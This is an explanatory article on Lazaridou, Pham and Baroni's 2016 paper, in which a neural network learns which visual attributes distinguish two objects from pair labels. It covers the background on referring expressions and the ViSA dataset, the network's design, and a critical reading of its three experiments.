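# "The red one!": Lazaridou, Pham and Baroni's 2016 paper on learning which properties single out an object

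## Reference and visual attributes before 2016

*The red one!* (Lazaridou, Pham and Baroni, 2016) presented a neural network that takes pictures of two objects and predicts which properties distinguish them. The network learns only from lists of the properties that differ between two objects, so its training data never include facts about a single object, such as that cats have tails.

Lazaridou, Pham and Baroni worked at the University of Trento in Italy, where they had spent the previous years linking word meanings to photographs. Their 2016 paper combines that work with an older problem in computational linguistics, which is how a program should choose words that let a listener find the intended object.

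### Choosing words that single out an object

A referring expression is a group of words, such as "the small dog" or "the red one", that a speaker uses to pick out one particular thing, the referent, for a listener. Programs that generate referring expressions traditionally take as input a database of each object's properties, entered by a person, rather than a picture. The program selects a few properties that together fit only the referent.

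The best-known treatment is Dale and Reiter's *Computational Interpretations of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions* (1994), which *Cognitive Science* published in 1995. Let $r$ be the referent and $C$ the set of other objects that have the listener's attention. A set $L$ of properties is a "distinguishing description" of $r$ if every property in $L$ is true of $r$ and every object in $C$ lacks at least one of them. Different properties in $L$ may exclude different objects.

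Dale and Reiter argue that finding the shortest such description takes too much computation. The problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it quickly in every case, and the number of combinations to try grows rapidly. For example, with 20 properties available and four needed, there are over 6,000 to check. So their Incremental Algorithm does not search for the shortest description. It tries the referent's properties in an order that the designer fixes in advance, keeps each one that excludes at least one object not yet excluded, never removes a property it has kept, and stops when no other object remains.

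Suppose the referent is a small black dog, and the listener can also see a large white dog and a small black cat. The algorithm considers type, then colour, then size. It tries "dog" first and keeps it because it excludes the cat. Next it tries "black", which excludes the white dog. Nothing is left to exclude, so it stops without considering size and produces "the black dog". If the designer had put size before colour, the same procedure would have produced "the small dog", which also identifies the referent.

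Because the algorithm never backtracks, it sometimes keeps a word it did not need, as people do. In a typical experiment of the kind Dale and Reiter review, someone has to identify a white bird shown with a black cup and a white cup. Most people say "the white bird", although "the bird" would be enough. The algorithm would produce the same phrase if it tried colour first, because it would choose "white" to exclude the black cup, add "bird" to exclude the white cup, and never go back to remove "white". Dale and Reiter designed the algorithm with this habit of speakers in mind.

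Lazaridou and colleagues say that a referring expression succeeds only if it distinguishes the referent from the other objects present. In the scene with the three animals, "the dog" fits two of them, so the listener can only guess which one is meant.

The condition is not sufficient, though, and Dale and Reiter give two kinds of example. In one, a speaker on a bus tells a stranger to get off one stop before she does. Her words fit exactly one bus stop, but the stranger has no way of knowing which. In the other, a speaker says "sit by the brown wooden table" in a room with only one table. The listener finds the table, but may also wonder why the speaker mentioned the wood. The philosopher Paul Grice had argued that listeners expect speakers to give as much information as the purpose requires and no more, and so look for a meaning in anything extra. It is less clear how often listeners do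 this, since people often say "the white bird" when "the bird" would be enough.

All of this assumes that the list of properties is already given. The algorithm was used in IDAS, a system that wrote help texts for complex electronic machinery. Its developers inspected the equipment by eye to decide which properties should come first, and they assumed that the reader could see any property the system mentioned. Lazaridou and colleagues set their paper apart on this point from the earlier literature, which Krahmer and van Deemter had surveyed in *Computational Generation of Referring Expressions* (2012). In the 2016 paper, the network is given photographs of the objects and has to extract the relevant properties itself.

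### Visual attributes and the ViSA dataset

The paper deals with visual attributes, which are named, visible properties that an object either has or lacks, such as has_tail or made_of_metal. They appeal to computer vision researchers because different kinds of things share them. Balls and oranges are both round, and a program that cannot name an unfamiliar animal may still detect its beak and long tail. Early collections were small. One covered 20 kinds of object with 64 attributes, and another covered 50 kinds of animal with 85.

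Silberer, Ferrari and Lapata (2013), in *Models of Semantic Representation with Visual Attributes*, built a much broader collection, now known as ViSA. Its entries are concepts such as bear, eggplant and bike, taken from a psychological study in which participants listed properties of the things named by 541 nouns. ImageNet, a large database of labelled photographs, includes 516 of these concepts and supplied about 688,000 pictures of them.

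Two authors did the annotation by hand. They started from the properties that participants had listed and kept only the visible ones, so for an eggplant they kept is_purple but not "a vegetable". For each concept, one annotator looked through a sample of the pictures and chose the attributes that applied, and the other reviewed the choices. They worked through one category at a time, starting with foods and then animals, to keep related concepts consistent. The participants' lists had omissions and errors. They gave pulp to oranges but not to lemons and left out the car's bumper, and eight people had wrongly said that catfish have scales.

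The 2013 paper reports 412 attributes, with about 19 per concept, while Silberer, Ferrari and Lapata (2017), in *Visually Grounded Meaning Representations*, describe a taxonomy of 636, with about 15 per concept. The 2016 paper cites the 2013 publication but gives the count as 636, so it evidently used the larger version.

ViSA's annotation describes concepts rather than individual pictures. A plum has a pit in ViSA, although most of the photographs show only the outside of the fruit. The entry for bike includes is_black, is_red, is_grey and is_silver, which is reasonable for bikes in general, but almost no single bike has all four colours. Pairing a ViSA entry with a particular photograph therefore introduces some errors.

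Silberer and colleagues used the dataset to train one classifier per attribute. For has_tail, the positive examples were pictures of every concept with that attribute, and the negative examples were all the other pictures. Each training picture was therefore labeled as having the attribute or not, a form of direct supervision that the 2016 network does not use.

To judge predictions of this kind, researchers usually report three numbers. Suppose a cat has five attributes in the dataset (has_tail, has_fur, has_claws, has_whiskers, has_4_legs) and a program predicts four: has_tail, has_fur, has_claws and has_wheels. Three of its four predictions are right, so its precision is 3/4, or 0.75. It found three of the five right answers, so its recall is 3/5, or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

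$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.60}{0.75 + 0.60} \approx 0.67$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a program can't get a high F1 by predicting every attribute. If it predicted all 636 attributes for a concept that has 15, its recall would be perfect, but its precision would be about 0.02 and its F1 about 0.05.

### Image vectors

The classifiers of 2013 used measurements of colour, texture and edges that researchers had designed by hand. By 2016 most of the field had moved to convolutional neural networks, which learn their own measurements from labelled photographs. These networks process a picture through a series of layers, the last of which gives a score for each object name the network was trained on. The layer just before it produces a long row of numbers that summarises the picture well enough for the last layer to name the object. Researchers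 found that they could give a trained network a new picture and use that row of numbers for a quite different task.

The result is an image vector. In the 2016 paper it has 4,096 numbers and comes from a network called VGG-19. The numbers are not labelled, and no single one stands for a property such as having a tail. The vectors are useful because pictures of similar things tend to get similar vectors. To represent a concept rather than one photograph of it, one can average the vectors of many photographs.

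The Trento group had evidence that these vectors capture a good deal of meaning. In *Combining Language and Vision with a Multimodal Skip-gram Model*, Lazaridou, Pham and Baroni (2015) compared them with human ratings of how similar two words are in meaning. On the word pairs from one benchmark for which they had pictures of both things, similarity between averaged image vectors correlated with the ratings at 0.54, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation for word vectors learned from text was 0.29. On a benchmark of looser relatedness, such as that between pickles and hamburgers, text vectors did somewhat better, at 0.68 against 0.62 for image vectors.

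### Word meanings from text and images

A word vector is also a row of numbers, but it comes from text. A program processes a large collection of writing and gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. This works well for many purposes but not for all. In *Grounding word representations in the visual world*, Baroni (2015) lists some colours that such models had assigned to familiar things: green for coffee, black for flour and blue for violins, presumably because people rarely write down the colours of such things.

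Lazaridou's first answer, in *Is this a wampimuk?* (Lazaridou, Bruni and Baroni, 2014), was to learn a translation between the two kinds of vector, called cross-modal mapping. The program trains on concepts that have both an image vector and a word vector. It learns a function, in the simplest case one large matrix, that turns the image vector for cat into something close to the word vector for "cat". It can then take a picture of something it has never had a label for, map the image vector into the space of words, and choose the nearest word as the name.

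Elliott, Kiela and Lazaridou (2016) illustrate the idea with the title's invented animal in their tutorial slides, *Multimodal Learning and Reasoning*. They imagine someone who has read that wampimuks live and behave like cats, then sees an animal that looks like a cat but isn't one and guesses that it must be a wampimuk. Cross-modal mapping gives the same result because the word vector for "wampimuk" lies near the one for "cat".

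The mapping leaves the word vectors as they were. The multimodal skip-gram model of 2015 changes the vectors themselves. Ordinary skip-gram learns a vector for each word by trying to predict the words around it. Lazaridou and colleagues added a second term to what the model maximises:

$$J = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl[ S_{\text{text}}(w_i) + S_{\text{image}}(w_i) \bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the number of words in the text and $w_i$ is the word at position $i$. The first term rewards good predictions of the neighbouring words. The second rewards a word vector for being closer to the image vector of its own concept than to those of other, randomly chosen concepts. The second term is zero for words without pictures, so the model learns those words from text alone.

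The text was a 2009 copy of Wikipedia with about 800 million words. The group had 100 pictures for each of 5,100 words and averaged them into one image vector per word. Only about one word in twenty of the running text had an image vector. In the text-only model, the nearest neighbours of "donut" were "fridge", "diner" and "candy", mostly places where one finds donuts. With pictures, they became "pizza", "sushi" and "sandwich". The three nearest neighbours of "owl" had included "squirrel", but with pictures they were all birds. Words without pictures also shifted, because their vectors depend on those of other words. For example, "tobacco" moved away from "coffee" and towards "cigar". Agreement with human ratings of visual similarity rose from 0.48 to 0.63.

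Naming new things was harder, though training with pictures helped. The group withheld the pictures for a quarter of the 5,100 words during training, then tested whether the model could find the right word from an image vector. The better of two versions ranked the right word first 2.2% of the time, against 1.5% for text-only vectors, and put it in the top fifty 43.5% of the time, against 36.1%. Random guessing would put it in the top fifty about 1% of the time.

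Baroni also reports a test closer to how children encounter words, using transcripts of a mother talking to her child with toys such as a ring and a hat in view. The model had to match each of 36 words to one of 17 objects. It reached an F score of 0.75, compared with 0.54 for an earlier model by other researchers and 0.83 for a combination of two other methods.

Even there, the model is trained only to predict words and pictures that somebody recorded beforehand, and its score doesn't depend on whether a listener understands anything. Lazaridou and colleagues start the 2016 paper from this limitation. They argue that people use language mainly to communicate, so a machine should learn it in a setting where it has something to communicate. Their long-term aim is a community of programs that learn to use language because it helps them succeed together. In their tutorial slides from August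 of the same year, Elliott and colleagues present cross-modal mapping as a general way to link words to things, but they also list the need for interactive learning among the open problems and ask whether systems should learn by "utility".

The multimodal skip-gram model gives "dog" one vector, regardless of what other objects are present. But a speaker referring to a small black dog has to know what is next to it, because "black" distinguishes it from a white dog but not from a black cat. The labels that Lazaridou, Pham and Baroni derived from ViSA for their 2016 network likewise depend on which two objects are being compared.

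## The data and the network

Lazaridou and colleagues needed to train their network on examples that show how two objects differ without describing either on its own. They derived these from ViSA and called the result the Discriminative Attribute Dataset.

### From concepts to pairs

ViSA has roughly 500 concepts. The group dropped those with ambiguous names, such as bat, which left 462. They then removed every attribute that none of the remaining concepts has, which left 573 attributes. They took about 100 pictures of each concept from ImageNet, some 46,000 in total, and used VGG-19 to turn each one into a vector.

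ViSA assigns attributes to concepts rather than to individual pictures, so some attributes do not fit a given picture. For example, is_green should distinguish an apple from a cat, but it does not for one pair of pictures in the paper. A dataset with separate attributes for each picture would avoid this problem. However, the ones available in 2016 each covered a single domain, such as clothes, animals or scenes, and had different lists of attributes, so the researchers could not merge them. They accepted the mismatches in ViSA, which they describe as a small amount of noise.

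They then split the concepts within each category, such as mammals or furniture, using 80% for training, 10% for choosing settings and 10% for the final test (roughly 370, 46 and 46 concepts). No test concept appears in training, so the network cannot do well by memorising what each concept is like. Every category appears in all three sets, though, so what the network learns about some mammals helps it with new ones.

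Finally, the researchers formed all possible pairs of training concepts. One object in each pair is the referent, which a listener would have to tell apart from the other, the context object. If order is ignored, 370 concepts give 370 × 369 / 2 = 68,265 pairs, close to the 70,000 the paper reports. With about 100 pictures of each concept, each pair of concepts corresponds to around 10,000 pairs of pictures.

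### What a label contains

Each pair of concepts has a label made up of 573 ones and zeros, one for each attribute. The value is 1 if exactly one of the two objects has the attribute, in which case the attribute is discriminative for that pair. If $P_r$ is the set of attributes that ViSA lists for the referent and $P_c$ the set for the context object, the ones mark the symmetric difference of the two sets:

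$$D = (P_r \setminus P_c) \cup (P_c \setminus P_r)$$

An average pair has 20 discriminative attributes. Four attributes of a cat and a sofa are enough to show every case that can occur:

| Attribute | Cat | Sofa | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| has_tail | yes | no | 1 |
| has_cushion | no | yes | 1 |
| has_legs | yes | yes | 0 |
| is_green | no | no | 0 |

If the cat and the sofa change places, the two middle columns swap and the last column stays the same. The label therefore doesn't show which object has the tail. A zero is also ambiguous, because it can mean that both objects have a property, as with legs, or that neither does, as with the colour green.

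A speaker who wants to distinguish a cat from a sofa can use has_tail and say "the one with a tail", but using has_cushion to say "the one with a cushion" would lead the listener to the sofa. Dale and Reiter required every property in a distinguishing description to be true of the referent, which rules out has_cushion for the cat. Lazaridou and colleagues count it as discriminative anyway, because the lack of a property can also identify something. A cat differs from a building, for example, in not being made of bricks. But to use made_of_bricks in a description, a speaker has to know whether the referent has the property or lacks it, and the network's output doesn't include that.

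Since ViSA lists every concept's attributes in full, the group could have trained on the lists directly. They chose labels for pairs because a measure of success in communication could later replace those labels. A speaker can notice whether a listener picked the right object, whereas nobody teaches a language by going through 573 attributes for each concept. The group made the replacement within months in *Towards Multi-Agent Communication-Based Language Learning* (Lazaridou, Pham and Baroni, 2016), where the same three weight matrices learn from a listener's choices.

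The labels are only a rough stand-in for a listener, though. A listener who took has_cushion in its ordinary sense would choose the sofa, but the label would be the same whichever object had the cushion. The label also gives much more information, since it covers all 573 attributes and a listener responds only to the word the speaker used.

### The network, layer by layer

The group named their model the Discriminative Attribute Network, or DAN. Each training example consists of a pair of concepts, with one picture of each chosen at random. The model's input is the two image vectors, $\mathbf{v}_r$ for the referent and $\mathbf{v}_c$ for the context object. VGG-19 does not change during training.

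The first step is the attribute layer, which gives each object a score for each attribute. It multiplies both image vectors by the same matrix:

$$\mathbf{a}_r = \mathbf{v}_r \mathbf{M}^a, \qquad \mathbf{a}_c = \mathbf{v}_c \mathbf{M}^a$$

$\mathbf{M}^a$ has 4,096 rows and 573 columns, or about 2.35 million numbers. Each column turns an image vector into a score for one attribute, such as has_tail or has_cushion.

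DAN then handles the attributes one at a time. For has_tail, it takes the cat's score and the sofa's score and puts them side by side. It multiplies these two numbers by a matrix $\mathbf{M}^d$ of size 2 × 60, which gives 60 new numbers, and applies the sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ to each, which squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1. A last matrix $\mathbf{M}^D$, of size 60 × 1, combines the 60 results into a single prediction. For attribute $k$:

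$$\hat{d}_k = \sigma\bigl([a_{r,k},\; a_{c,k}]\,\mathbf{M}^d\bigr)\,\mathbf{M}^D$$

DAN uses the same $\mathbf{M}^d$ and $\mathbf{M}^D$ for all 573 attributes. These two matrices together contain only 180 numbers, so nearly everything the network learns about pictures has to be in $\mathbf{M}^a$.

Because both objects go through the same $\mathbf{M}^a$, a picture of a cat gets the same has_tail score whether the other picture shows a sofa or an apple. That score has to work in comparisons with 369 other concepts, so Lazaridou and colleagues expected the scores to end up describing the objects themselves, although no training example describes an object on its own.

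Training reduces the mean squared error between the label and the prediction:

$$L = \frac{1}{573}\sum_{k=1}^{573} (d_k - \hat{d}_k)^2$$

The group used rmsprop, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, and processed 32 examples at a time. They chose the number 60 and the other settings by performance on the validation concepts. A low error is not very informative here, because a network that predicted zero for every attribute would get 553 of the 573 right in an average pair and have an error of only 0.035.

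Suppose DAN predicts 0.2 for has_tail when the pictures show a cat and a sofa. The label is 1, so the two objects' scores should be further apart. For this pair alone, training could move either score equally well, but other pairs limit the choice. A cat and an apple also differ in has_tail, while a sofa and an apple do not, so the sofa and the apple need similar scores and the cat needs a different one.

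### Why the comparison needs a hidden layer

An attribute is discriminative if one object has it and the other doesn't, which is an exclusive-or. Let $x$ and $y$ be the two objects' scores for an attribute, with 1 for "has" and 0 for "lacks". The output should be high for (1, 0) and (0, 1), and low for (0, 0) and (1, 1).

No single linear step can do this. A linear step computes $f(x,y) = w_1x + w_2y + b$, and for any choice of weights

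$$f(1,0) + f(0,1) = f(0,0) + f(1,1)$$

The two outputs on the left should both be above some threshold and the two on the right both below it, so the sums cannot be equal. Yang (2025) uses the same case in *XOR, perceptron, and Multi-layer Neural Networks* to teach students why networks have hidden layers. A single-layer perceptron can compute "and" and "or", but exclusive-or needs at least one hidden layer.

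DAN has 60 units in that layer, and two would be enough. For example:

$$\sigma(20(x-y)-10) + \sigma(20(y-x)-10)$$

If $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, the first term is $\sigma(10)$, or about 0.99995, and the second is practically zero. If $x = 0$ and $y = 1$, the terms swap values. If the scores are equal, both terms are $\sigma(-10)$ and the sum is about 0.0001.

The constant −10 in each term is a bias, a number that the network adds regardless of the input. The paper describes three weight matrices but doesn't mention biases, perhaps because they are routine. DAN could work without them. Some hidden units could together produce a value that rises from 0 and levels off at 2 once either score reaches 1, while others produce $x + y$. Subtracting the second from the first gives 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four cases.

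### What the labels leave undetermined

Labels that omit which object has the tail lose very little information, although Lazaridou and colleagues do not calculate how much.

For has_tail, the labels on the pairs that match the cat with each of the other 369 training concepts show whether each concept is like the cat in this respect. These labels divide all the concepts into two groups, one with tails and one without, but do not show which group is which. The remaining pairs do not show this either, because every label would stay the same if all the concepts with tails lost them and all the others gained them. The pair labels therefore determine all 370 yes-or-no facts about tails except for one overall choice between "has" and "lacks".

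There is a published result to the same effect. *Pairwise Supervision Can Provably Elicit a Decision Boundary* (2020) deals with programs that learn to sort things into two classes from examples marked "same class" or "different class". Suppose that a program misclassifies a share $e$ of single objects, under whichever naming of the two classes suits it better. It gets a pair wrong when it misclassifies exactly one of the two objects, which happens with probability $r = 2e(1-e)$ if it draws them independently. Solving for $e$ gives the paper's formula:

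$$e = \frac{1 - \sqrt{1-2r}}{2}$$

A program that is wrong about 18% of pairs is therefore wrong about 10% of single objects. Improving on pairs always means improving on single objects, if we allow the two names to be swapped. The pairs contain enough information to find the right division, but gradient descent may not find it as easily from pairs as from direct labels.

The swap changes what the attribute layer means without affecting DAN's predictions for pairs. If has_tail were reversed, DAN would still predict correctly that a tail distinguishes a cat from a sofa, but anyone who looked up the scores for single objects would conclude that sofas have tails and cats don't.

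Researchers now call problems of this sort "reasoning shortcuts". In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) give the example of a car that must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. If the training data only show when to stop, the network's red_light unit may learn to respond to pedestrians too, and the car will still stop whenever it should.

DAN also learns the comparison, and Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues analyse networks of this type in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025). One of their tasks is to predict whether two handwritten digits have an odd sum, which is again an exclusive-or because the sum is odd when exactly one digit is odd. A network can get every training example right by detecting only whether each digit is odd, without learning to tell a 3 from a 7. DAN is safer in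 one respect. Its output for has_tail depends only on the two has_tail scores, so the network cannot swap the meanings of has_tail and has_cushion. Bortolotti and colleagues regard a negated concept as harmless if the later layer reverses the negation. Negating both inputs to an exclusive-or leaves the result unchanged, so the later layer does not even need to reverse the negation, and the labels cannot correct it.

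### How rare attributes could settle the question

The pairs are enough to tell the two groups apart if one also knows which group is larger. If 40 of the 370 concepts have tails, a concept with a tail differs from 330 others in this respect, and a concept without one differs from only 40. Someone who knows that most concepts lack tails can therefore find the ones that have them by counting these differences. *Pairwise Supervision Can Provably Elicit a Decision Boundary* includes a proof that this works in general, and that pairs alone can never show which group is which if the groups are equally large.

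Bao, Niu and Sugiyama (2018), in *Classification from Pairwise Similarity and Unlabeled Data*, had reached a similar conclusion for a method that uses only "same" pairs and unlabelled examples. They had in mind surveys on sensitive subjects, where people who won't state their religion or politics may be willing to say whose beliefs they share. A researcher who knows which belief is more common can then work out who holds which.

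Nobody gives DAN this fact, but attributes in the dataset are rare, and that may have much the same effect. The paper does not discuss this possibility. An average pair differs in only 20 of 573 attributes, or about 3.5%. If all attributes were equally common and independent of one another, each concept would have a given attribute with probability $p$, where $2p(1-p) = 20/573$. This makes $p$ about 0.018. Both objects would have the attribute with probability $p^2$, or about 0.0003. So when at least one object has an attribute, both would have it only about 1% of the time.

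Some real attributes are more common than others, and some tend to occur together, as tails and legs do in many animals. *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues, 2018) uses almost the same selection from ViSA and reports an average of 11 attributes per concept. Two concepts then have 22 between them, counting shared ones twice. If 20 of these differ, the concepts share one of their 21 distinct attributes, which is nearer 5% than 1%. Both averages are rounded, so anything from 1% to 8% is possible.

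In either case, DAN can get most answers right without an exclusive-or. A plain "or", which is high if at least one object has the attribute, is wrong only when both objects have it, which happens mostly with pairs of similar things, such as two animals with tails. A plain "or" is also easier to learn, because adding the two scores approximates it.

Swapping "has" and "lacks" for both objects never changes the result of an exclusive-or, but it can change the result of an "or". Suppose DAN has learned something close to an "or", but its scores for has_tail are reversed, so objects without a tail score high. In most pairs neither object has a tail, so both scores would be high and DAN would wrongly predict that the tail is discriminative. Training would correct this quickly. Since all 573 attributes go through the same $\mathbf{M}^d$ and $\mathbf{M}^D$, their scores would all have to run in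 the same direction. If each attribute had its own comparison weights, the direction could differ from one attribute to another.

This still leaves the overall sign undetermined. If every number in $\mathbf{M}^a$ and $\mathbf{M}^d$ changes sign, the minus signs cancel and the predictions stay exactly the same, but every attribute score is reversed. Training doesn't favor either version, so the outcome probably depends on the random initial weights. The two versions are easy to tell apart afterwards because attributes are rare, so the few concepts whose scores stand out from the rest should be the ones that have the attribute.

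## The three experiments and what they show

Lazaridou, Pham and Baroni ran three tests to see whether DAN could predict the differences between concepts it had never seen in training, whether its attribute layer had learned the properties of individual objects, and whether its predictions would help a person pick out an object in a photograph.

### Predicting differences between new concepts

The first test used 2,000 pairs of test concepts. ViSA has no attributes for individual pictures, so Lazaridou and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the pictures of a concept and gave DAN the two averages. An average over many apples matches a description of apples in general better than any one photograph does, but it is also an easier input. They counted an attribute as predicted if DAN's output for it was above 0.5.

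Lazaridou, Pham and Baroni compared DAN with three alternatives. The first was a random baseline that guessed each attribute at the rate at which it was discriminative in the training pairs. The second was a network that did the same job as DAN without an attribute layer. The third learned directly from each concept's list of attributes, predicted a list for each of the two objects, and picked the attributes that appeared on only one of the two lists. The table's two right-hand columns convert the scores into counts for a pair with 20 true differences.

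| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 10 | 5 |
| Direct supervision, then symmetric difference | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 10 | 5 |
| No attribute layer | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 7 | 4 |
| Random baseline | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 3 | 17 |

So DAN finds about half of the differences, and a third of its predictions are wrong. Recall is lower than precision partly because of the cut-off. Training on squared error pushes each output towards the probability that the attribute is discriminative, so a cut-off of 0.5 leaves out every attribute that is less likely than not to be discriminative. With a lower cut-off, DAN would find more differences but make more errors, and the group did not tune this setting.

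The random baseline is weak. A program that ignored the pictures and always predicted the 20 attributes that differ most often would beat it, and the paper gives no score for such a program. Some of DAN's lead over 0.16 may therefore come from learning which attributes differ most often.

Removing the attribute layer hardly changes precision but reduces the number of correct predictions by a third. Lazaridou and colleagues think attributes give the network more general information, which helps with new concepts. This is plausible, since a column of weights that detects tails on dogs and horses should also work for a cat. But they acknowledge that the layer adds parameters, so some of the improvement could come from a larger network.

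The comparison with direct supervision is the most informative of the three. Lazaridou and colleagues left it out of the first version of the paper, posted in March 2016, and added it in May. Readers of the March version could not tell whether DAN missed half the differences because pair labels are a poor way to teach attributes or because the task is hard. The directly supervised network misses just as many, so the cause is probably something both networks share, such as the image vectors, the annotation, or having only 370 concepts to learn from.

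DAN's lead of 0.01 means little. There are about 46 test concepts, which make only 1,035 pairs if order is ignored, so the 2,000 pairs probably include most of these twice, with the roles exchanged. Each concept appears in about one pair in 23, so a few unusual concepts could change every score in the table. The paper also reports a single score for each model, with no repeated training runs to show how much the scores vary with the random initial weights.

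### Reading attributes off single objects

For the second test, the group gave DAN the same averaged vectors but looked at the attribute layer instead of the final output. They counted a concept as having an attribute if its score for that attribute was above a cut-off, then compared the results with ViSA.

| Model | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silberer and colleagues | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
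| DAN | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Direct supervision | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Random baseline | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

For a concept with 11 attributes, DAN would predict about 12 and get 7 of them right. Its scores must also have been high for attributes the concept has and low for those it lacks. The pair labels don't guarantee this, and reversed scores would have given an F1 near zero.

The two versions of the paper differ on how the cut-off was set. In March the group wrote that they learned it from the validation concepts. The published version repeats this but then gives the value as 0.5 "without tuning", with identical results. The scale of these scores is arbitrary, because doubling every number in $\mathbf{M}^a$ and halving every number in $\mathbf{M}^d$ leaves DAN's predictions unchanged, so it would be a little lucky if an untuned 0.5 worked well. If the group did learn the cut-off,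 they used the true attributes of about 46 concepts to set one number, which is a small exception to the rule that DAN gets no information about single objects.

Lazaridou and colleagues conclude that the result confirms "the power of discriminativeness as a driving force in building semantic representations". They connect it to structuralism, the view in linguistics that a word's meaning comes from its contrasts with other words.

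The results support a narrower claim. For each attribute, the pair labels split the concepts into two groups and leave open only which group has the attribute, so a network that learns well from them should do about as well as one that learns from the lists. It might need more data, however. In *Pairwise Supervision Can Provably Elicit a Decision Boundary*, the guaranteed limit on the extra error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of pairs, so halving the limit takes 16 times as many pairs. But DAN had plenty of pairs, since each training concept appeared in 369 of them. As for structuralism, people had already chosen the 573 attributes and decided which concepts have them. DAN learned to recognise these distinctions in pictures and did not have to discover any of its own.

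DAN's lead of 0.03 also doesn't show that pair labels are better than direct ones. The directly supervised network has a hidden layer, whereas DAN maps the image vector to attribute scores in one linear step. With so few training concepts, the simpler design may generalise better regardless of the labels.

Lazaridou, Pham and Baroni treat the 0.70 from 2013 as an upper limit on what DAN could reach, because Silberer and colleagues had an easier task. They trained on up to 350 pictures of each concept and tested on other pictures of the same concepts, so a classifier that could recognise an eggplant had already learned the attributes of eggplants. But Silberer and colleagues also used older, hand-designed image measurements and only 350 attributes, so 0.70 is a rough comparison rather than a true limit.

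Better image vectors would probably help. Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025), in *Seeing What Tastes Good*, ran a similar test with newer networks. They averaged the image vectors for each of 1,854 concepts, trained a simple classifier for each of 278 attributes, and tested it on concepts left out of training. They measured how far F1 exceeded what guessing would achieve, in percentage points. A network trained to name objects in the same 1,000 ImageNet categories as VGG-19 scored 29, while SigLIP, trained to match pictures with captions, scored 50.

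Oneata and colleagues also point out that a classifier for "tastes good" can succeed by recognising food, without detecting anything about taste. Across the networks they tested, classifiers did better on attributes that mostly belong to a single category, with correlations as high as 0.59. DAN's test concepts came from the same categories as its training concepts, so it could likewise recognise an unfamiliar animal as a mammal and predict legs, fur and a tail without detecting any of them. Scores for pairs within one category would help to show whether it did this, but the 2016 paper reports only overall figures.

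### The ReferIt pilot

The third experiment used single objects in ordinary photographs from ReferIt, a collection of referring expressions that people produced for objects in pictures, with a box drawn around each object. The researchers kept the expressions that contain one of DAN's attributes. For example, "the red car" would give the box around the car and the attribute is_red.

They then paired each referent with an object from a different photograph. The second object's expression could not contain the attribute but had to share as many words as possible with the referent's expression, which produced pairs such as two cars. They used at most 20 pairs per attribute and 790 in total, so the test covers at least 40 attributes. The method isn't exact, because a person may have called the second car "the parked car" even though it was also red.

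DAN was the same network as before, with no further training. Its predictions included the person's attribute for 12% of the pairs. A random baseline, which guessed attributes according to how common they are in ViSA, reached 15%, but it made about 20 guesses per pair, while DAN made about 4. With 4 guesses, the baseline would have reached roughly 3%, so each of DAN's predictions was about four times as likely to match as one of the baseline's.

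Still, DAN missed the attribute the person had named in 88% of cases. That figure overstates its errors, since two objects usually differ in several ways and the person named only one or two. So the group also tested whether people could use the predictions. For 100 of the pairs, they showed two people, one of them an author of the paper, both pictures and the attribute DAN scored highest. Each person separately chose the object they thought the attribute referred to. They chose the same object in 78 pairs, which the group counted as successes. Two people guessing at random would agree on about 50 pairs, and would agree on 78 or more less than once in a thousand times.

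As the paper describes it, this measures whether the two people agreed, not whether they found the referent. If DAN's top attribute for a cat and a sofa is has_cushion, both people choose the sofa, and the pair counts as a success even if the cat was the referent.

This could affect a large share of the pairs. DAN is trained to give the same answer whichever object is the referent, so its top attribute should rarely change if the cat and the sofa swap roles. The two people would then point to the sofa both times and be right once. Even if they always agreed, they would find the referent only half the time, averaged over both role assignments, no better than guessing. The true figure in the pilot, which the paper doesn't give, may have been somewhat higher because the group had selected referents that a person had described with one of the attributes. In a later test, in 2017, the group did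 count how often people found the right picture.

DAN already computes the information it would need to avoid naming an attribute that the referent lacks. Its attribute layer scores the cat and the sofa separately for has_cushion, and a program could compare those scores before producing a description. The program could then choose an attribute that the referent has, or output "the one without a cushion".

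The 78% agreement is better evidence for a more modest claim, that DAN's top attribute often fits one picture better than the other. If the two people agreed whenever the attribute clearly separated the objects and guessed independently otherwise, it separated them in about 56 of the 100 pairs, and the people agreed by chance on about half of the other 44.

When the two people disagreed, the attribute was either too general or obvious in both objects. This happened mostly when the objects belonged to the same category, and the paper illustrates it with a pair for which DAN chose is_round. The training data make such failures likely. DAN never saw a pair of two cars, and pictures of red and black cars had the same label, so nothing taught it to tell cars apart by their colour. Yet people most need phrases like "the red one" for objects of the same kind, since "the cat" is enough to distinguish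 a cat from a sofa.

### How reliable the labels are

Lazaridou and colleagues attribute some of DAN's errors to noise in ViSA's labels, which they say keeps the highest realistic score fairly low. Sources of noise include colours that vary from picture to picture and attributes that annotators left out.

Oneata and colleagues note that the property lists behind ViSA, which the psychologist Ken McRae and colleagues had collected, give teeth to tigers but not to cats. Leaving has_teeth off the cat's list makes that property's label wrong for every pair that includes the cat. Teeth then count as a difference between a cat and a tiger, but not between a cat and a sofa.

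Silberer and colleagues had repaired many such gaps. An average concept has 19 attributes in their 2013 data, and McRae's participants had not listed about 14.5 of them. Lists made without such checking are therefore very incomplete, as Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) also found in *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts*. Their participants listed "has a long neck" for giraffes and swans but for few other things, although most people agree when asked that it is also true of a duck, a beer bottle and a cello. The average concept had about 20 listed features of all kinds, and about 700 after two language models had checked every combination of concept and feature. Some of the additions will be the models' mistakes. Some questions also have no agreed answer, since people were not unanimous on about 40% of the combinations that at least five of them judged.

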